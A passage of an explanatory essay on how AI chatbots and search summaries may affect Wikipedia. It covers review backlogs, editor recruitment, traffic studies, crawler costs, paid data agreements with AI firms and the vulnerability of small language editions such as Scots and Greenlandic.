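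Bots can do some of the upkeep. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) report in *Wikipedia at 25* that approved bots made nearly 40% of edits in 2024, including link fixes and updates to statistics. But a bot can update a figure only if it has a source for the new one, and a person usually has to notice when, for example, a museum has closed. Some problems go unfixed for years. In March 2026, Wikipedia's maintenance list still had 833 articles with statements that editors had marked as unsourced in February 2007.

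### How a backlog grows

New articles need review as well. If *a* new articles arrive each week, reviewers spend *h* hours in total and each review takes *m* hours, then

weekly change in the backlog = *a* − *h* ÷ *m*

Suppose 2,000 articles arrive each week, reviewers spend 400 hours and a review takes 12 minutes. They can then review exactly 2,000 articles, so the backlog stays at zero. Small changes upset this balance:

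| Change | Arrivals per week | Reviews per week | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 10% more articles | 2,200 | 2,000 | 10,400 |
| 10% fewer reviewing hours | 2,000 | 1,800 | 10,400 |
| Reviews take 15 minutes | 2,000 | 1,600 | 20,800 |
| All three | 2,200 | 1,440 | 39,520 |

Chatbots could cause all three changes, since they make articles quicker to write and slower to check, and some reviewers may give up when the queue keeps growing.

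The English Wikipedia's real queue behaves much like this. A reviewers' newsletter, copied on Wikipedia's *User talk:Wugapodes*, put arrivals at 2,000 articles a week in 2022. In October of that year, volunteers held a drive that cut the backlog from 9,700 to zero, according to another copy on Wikipedia's *User talk:Alsee*. To do that while new articles kept arriving, they must have reviewed about 4,200 a week. They then slowed down, and by September 2023, Wikipedia's *New pages patrol/Newsletter* reported 11,300 articles awaiting review. If arrivals stayed at 2,000 a week, that was more than five weeks' worth, though reviewers had left only about one new article in eight unreviewed since the drive.

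On March 25, 2026, Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/STEM* (2026) listed 603 unreviewed articles on science and technology, including one from the previous September. Newcomers can submit drafts for review before publication, and Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/Pending AfC submissions* listed 2,494 drafts awaiting review in spring 2025. That August, Samwalton9-WMF (2025), a Wikimedia Foundation employee, began looking into concerns that AI-generated drafts were adding to this queue.

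### How many people do the work

Seets and colleagues report more than 600,000 active users across all language editions, 45% of them on the English one. An active user is an account holder who has made at least one edit in the last 30 days. The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 estimates only about 273,000 editors across all editions. The totals use different definitions, and adding up the editions may double-count people who edit more than one. Neither total measures review capacity, because most people who fix a typo never review an article.

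Fewer people are joining. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, a personal essay by a former chair of the Foundation's board, written with help from Claude, gives these monthly averages:

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New registrations | 317,000 | 286,000 | 202,000 |
| Edits by registered people | 15.6 million | 21.6 million | 21.4 million |

Henner concludes that a shrinking group is doing more work. The numbers only partly support this, because all the growth in edits came before 2021, while most of the fall in registrations came afterwards, and many people who register never edit. The numbers also appear to cover all the Foundation's projects, including Wikidata, where people can make thousands of small edits with automated tools.

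The Foundation also says in its plan that the most active administrators and other volunteers with special powers are not being replaced fast enough. Losing them would affect review more than a similar fall in casual editors. The English edition is also vulnerable because it depends on one charity, Wiki Education, for nearly a fifth of its new active editors.

### The argument that AI starves its own sources

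Many people fear that AI will weaken the reference works it relies on. Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25* sets out the main steps:

1. Chatbots and search engines answer questions with information from Wikipedia.
2. Fewer people visit Wikipedia itself.
3. Fewer visitors become editors.
4. Editors correct mistakes more slowly, so quality falls.

AI developers would eventually suffer too, because they would be training and testing models on a worse encyclopedia. Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) describes Wikimedia's older relationship with search engines as a symbiosis and its new one with AI as having "a broken social contract". The first step in this chain of effects is well established, but the evidence gets weaker with each later step.

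### Do AI answers reduce visits?

Wikipedia's human page views were 8% lower from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Human readers are hard to count because some bots imitate them. An apparent surge in readers from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots.

The decline began before chatbots. *Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026) found that views of 5,000 core articles in eight languages were 26% lower in the year to March 2026 than in 2016–2019. English lost 15%, the least of the eight, and Spanish and Portuguese lost the most. Articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology lost 43% to 85%, while biographies and geography did much better. Villa thinks language models are probably the largest cause, but also mentions social media, apps and changes to Google's search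 results. If chatbots were the only cause, English would probably have lost more, because it is the language they handle best.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) isolate one cause of falling search traffic in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*: Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024, but had not done so in Germany or France by that December, when the study's data end. The researchers compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions. Average monthly visits per article from search engines fell 15.7% for the English articles, from 4,222 to 3,559, and 10.8% for the German ones, from 624 to 557. If the English figure had also fallen by 10.8%, it would have been 3,764. The actual figure was 5.45% lower than that, which is the estimated effect of AI Overviews. A comparison with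 French articles gave an estimate of 4.8%.

That amounts to about 100 million lost visits a month. Only about 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on Americans was probably larger than 5%. The estimate assumes that English and German traffic would otherwise have changed in proportion. It is no longer statistically clear if the two would have diverged by more than about 40% of the largest change seen before May 2024. Google disputes how the study measures referrals, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

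*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also found that people who saw an AI Overview on Google were less likely to click on a result and more likely to end their session. This alone doesn't prove that the Overviews caused the difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a two-week field experiment with 1,000 people in which AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks.

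Studies of ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia readership have had mixed results. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) studied twelve language editions and found that views may have grown more slowly where ChatGPT was available. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) suspected that averages hid differences between articles. They asked GPT-3.5 to write its own versions of 2,206 popular, fairly new English articles and measured how similar these were to the originals. After ChatGPT's launch, among articles up to six months old, those that GPT-3.5 could imitate well got about 29,000 fewer views per month relative to the others, mainly because views of the others rose.

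Jimmy Wales told AFP in June 2026 that the fall in human traffic was "meaningful" but "not a disaster" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). The article gives the fall as 8% without specifying the period, so it may be repeating the 2025 figure.

### Do fewer visits mean fewer editors?

By the Foundation's estimates, Wikipedia has about one editor for every 5,500 readers. If all readers were equally likely to become editors, losing 8% of readers would eventually mean about 22,000 fewer editors. The real loss could be smaller, because the people a chatbot easily satisfies, such as those who want a single date, were probably never likely to edit. Readers who read a whole article and notice a mistake are more likely to become editors, and they may still visit.

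The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) said in a March bulletin that the drop in readers was already affecting new accounts and contributions. Henner's figures are consistent with this, since page views fell by about 8% and registrations by 29% between 2021 and 2025. But the loss of readers can't explain the whole fall in registrations unless the readers who left were much more likely than average to register. Other causes may include the shift to reading on phones, where editing is harder, and newcomers giving up when others revert their work.

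The direct studies found little effect on editing. Reeves, Yin and Simperl found no effect on the number of edits or editors. In Lyu and colleagues' study, new articles that ChatGPT could imitate got about seven fewer edits a month than expected, but chance could plausibly explain the difference. For articles older than ten months, the estimates were close to zero. Lyu and colleagues' abstract reports a decline in editing more confidently than these results justify.

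Both studies cover only the first year or so after ChatGPT's launch, which may be too soon to show an effect on editing, because existing editors can carry on for years after the number of newcomers falls. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience encourages people to contribute, so some editors may also lose interest as readers leave. This part of the argument depends on how many editors Wikipedia loses for each million visits it loses, which nobody has yet measured.

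### Has quality fallen?

On at least one measure, Wikipedia has improved while recruitment has declined. The Signpost reports that the number of English articles tagged as having no sources fell from over 314,000 to about 39,000 in fifteen years. More than 120 people joined a drive in March 2026 to reduce that number further. This is good evidence that a small, organised group can clear a large backlog if new cases arrive slowly enough. The drop is weaker evidence of improved accuracy, because an article can leave the list once it has a single footnote, and far more articles still carry tags asking for further citations.

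In Villa's figures, the tenth of English core articles that had gone longest without a substantial edit lost 34% of their views, while the most recently edited tenth lost 7%. In Japanese, the difference was only one percentage point. Neglect may drive readers away, perhaps because search engines rank neglected articles lower. Low readership may also lead to neglect, since people have less reason to update an article that few others read.

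If quality does fall, it will probably show first in articles with few editors. Popular articles could stay accurate for years while articles on local politicians and minor chemicals fell out of date, and the average quality of the whole encyclopedia might hardly change.

### Why Stack Overflow lost more

A knowledge source can shrink quickly. Research summarised by Song and colleagues found that ChatGPT's release sharply reduced the number of questions asked on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. ChatGPT has had uneven effects on Wikipedia's readership and slight effects on editing.

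One reason is that a question on Stack Overflow is itself a contribution. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, there is no question for others to answer or learn from, so the site loses a contributor as well as a reader. Someone who asks a chatbot when Korsund was born usually wouldn't have contributed to Wikipedia anyway. Wikipedia's editors mostly aren't looking for a quick answer, and Reeves, Yin and Simperl suggest that editing has survived because it is more social than reading.

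The subject also matters. Chatbots are good at programming, and a programmer can often test an answer by running the code. Wikipedia covers far more subjects, but its articles on technology and mathematics have lost readers fastest.

### The cost of scraping and the paid agreements

AI companies have added to Wikipedia's costs while sending it few readers. Web crawlers, AI bots and other programs viewed its pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to Seets and colleagues. Crawler traffic can be more expensive to serve than the same amount of human traffic, because crawlers request obscure pages that the Foundation doesn't keep ready on its fastest servers. Across websites in general, Anthropic's crawlers collected nearly 50,000 pages for each visitor Anthropic sent back, and OpenAI's collected 887, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare cited by Henner.

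Wales told AFP that AI companies should "pay their fair share", because "hammering us with millions of requests costs real money". He gave no figure. He added that the Foundation was starting to block companies that misbehaved.

Some companies pay the Foundation for fast, reliable delivery of text that anyone can copy for free. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* reports that the Foundation's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, announced agreements with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity in January 2026. Google was among its first customers in 2022. The Foundation is limited in what it can charge, since a company that finds the price too high can download the free copies.

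Enterprise earned $3.4 million in the 2023–24 financial year, before the new agreements. Henner puts this at 1.8% of the Foundation's revenue. If Enterprise had earned ten times as much and the Foundation's other revenue had stayed the same, its share would still have been only about 15%.

### What the money can buy

Techdirt calls the new money crucial to Wikipedia's quality, but the Foundation doesn't pay people to edit articles. In the backlog example, better servers don't change how many hours reviewers work or how long each review takes. A tool that cut a review from 12 minutes to 11 would let the same people review about 2,180 articles a week, almost enough to keep up with 10% more arrivals. Payments from AI companies can therefore increase review capacity if the Foundation spends them on tools for reviewers or on keeping newcomers. Its plan includes personalised dashboards for new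 editors and easier editing on phones.

Henner goes further and suggests considering pay for some kinds of work. The faulty work of the Open Knowledge Association's paid translators is a reason for caution. Paying people to check sources might work better if their pay didn't depend on how many articles they approved. Paying them could still discourage volunteers who do the same job for free.

Payment could also threaten Wikipedia's independence. About 7.7 million people donated in 2023–24, so no ordinary donor can demand much, but five or six customers who supplied a third of the budget could. They could influence which software the Foundation builds or how firmly it blocks their crawlers. They would have no direct power over articles, because volunteers decide the content and have repeatedly resisted the Foundation. Enterprise brought in 1.8% of revenue, which gave its customers little leverage.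 The Foundation could keep that leverage small by limiting the share of its budget that comes from any one company and publishing the amounts.

Refusing the money has risks too. Donations come largely from people who see appeals on Wikipedia's pages, so if visits kept falling, the Foundation would lose income while still having to pay for the crawlers' traffic.

### Small editions

The English Wikipedia can organise a drive to clear a growing backlog, but an edition with very few fluent editors can't. If two people who know the language well each spend three hours a week on review, at 12 minutes an article, they can review 30 articles a week between them. One person with a translation program could add that many in an afternoon. Even the much larger Korean edition fell behind on reviewing WikiVault's translations.

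The Scots Wikipedia had this problem before chatbots existed. In August 2020, it emerged that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots, a language closely related to English, had created nearly 23,000 of the edition's articles. They were largely in English, with the spelling changed to suggest a Scottish accent. Robert McColl Millar, a professor of linguistics at the University of Aberdeen, said they showed very limited knowledge of Scots. A journalist had made a similar criticism of the site's language in 2014.

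Reviewing 23,000 articles at 30 a week would take nearly 15 years. Press attention brought in Scots speakers and editors from other editions, who deleted most of the teenager's articles. The Scots edition had about 55,000 articles in 2018. In late November 2026 it had 34,043 articles and three administrators. If two of them left, one person would have to handle every deletion and block. Such a small group may also find it harder to resist a takeover.

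The Greenlandic edition, which closed after faulty AI-supported translations flooded it, had too few fluent readers for a similar rescue. Closing it kept people from adding more bad text but left what was already there in copies people had made. Such copies do more harm in a language with little other writing online, because they make up a larger share of the text a model can learn from. A model trained on them may then produce worse translations, which someone can paste into another website.

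For every language edition, researchers now publish monthly figures on how many editors stay, the mix of newcomers and experienced editors, and whether new administrators are replacing old ones. A developer could check these before using a small edition as an anchor. But the figures don't show whether editors know the language. A newcomer as productive as the teenager who wrote for Scots Wikipedia without knowing Scots would make an edition look healthier.
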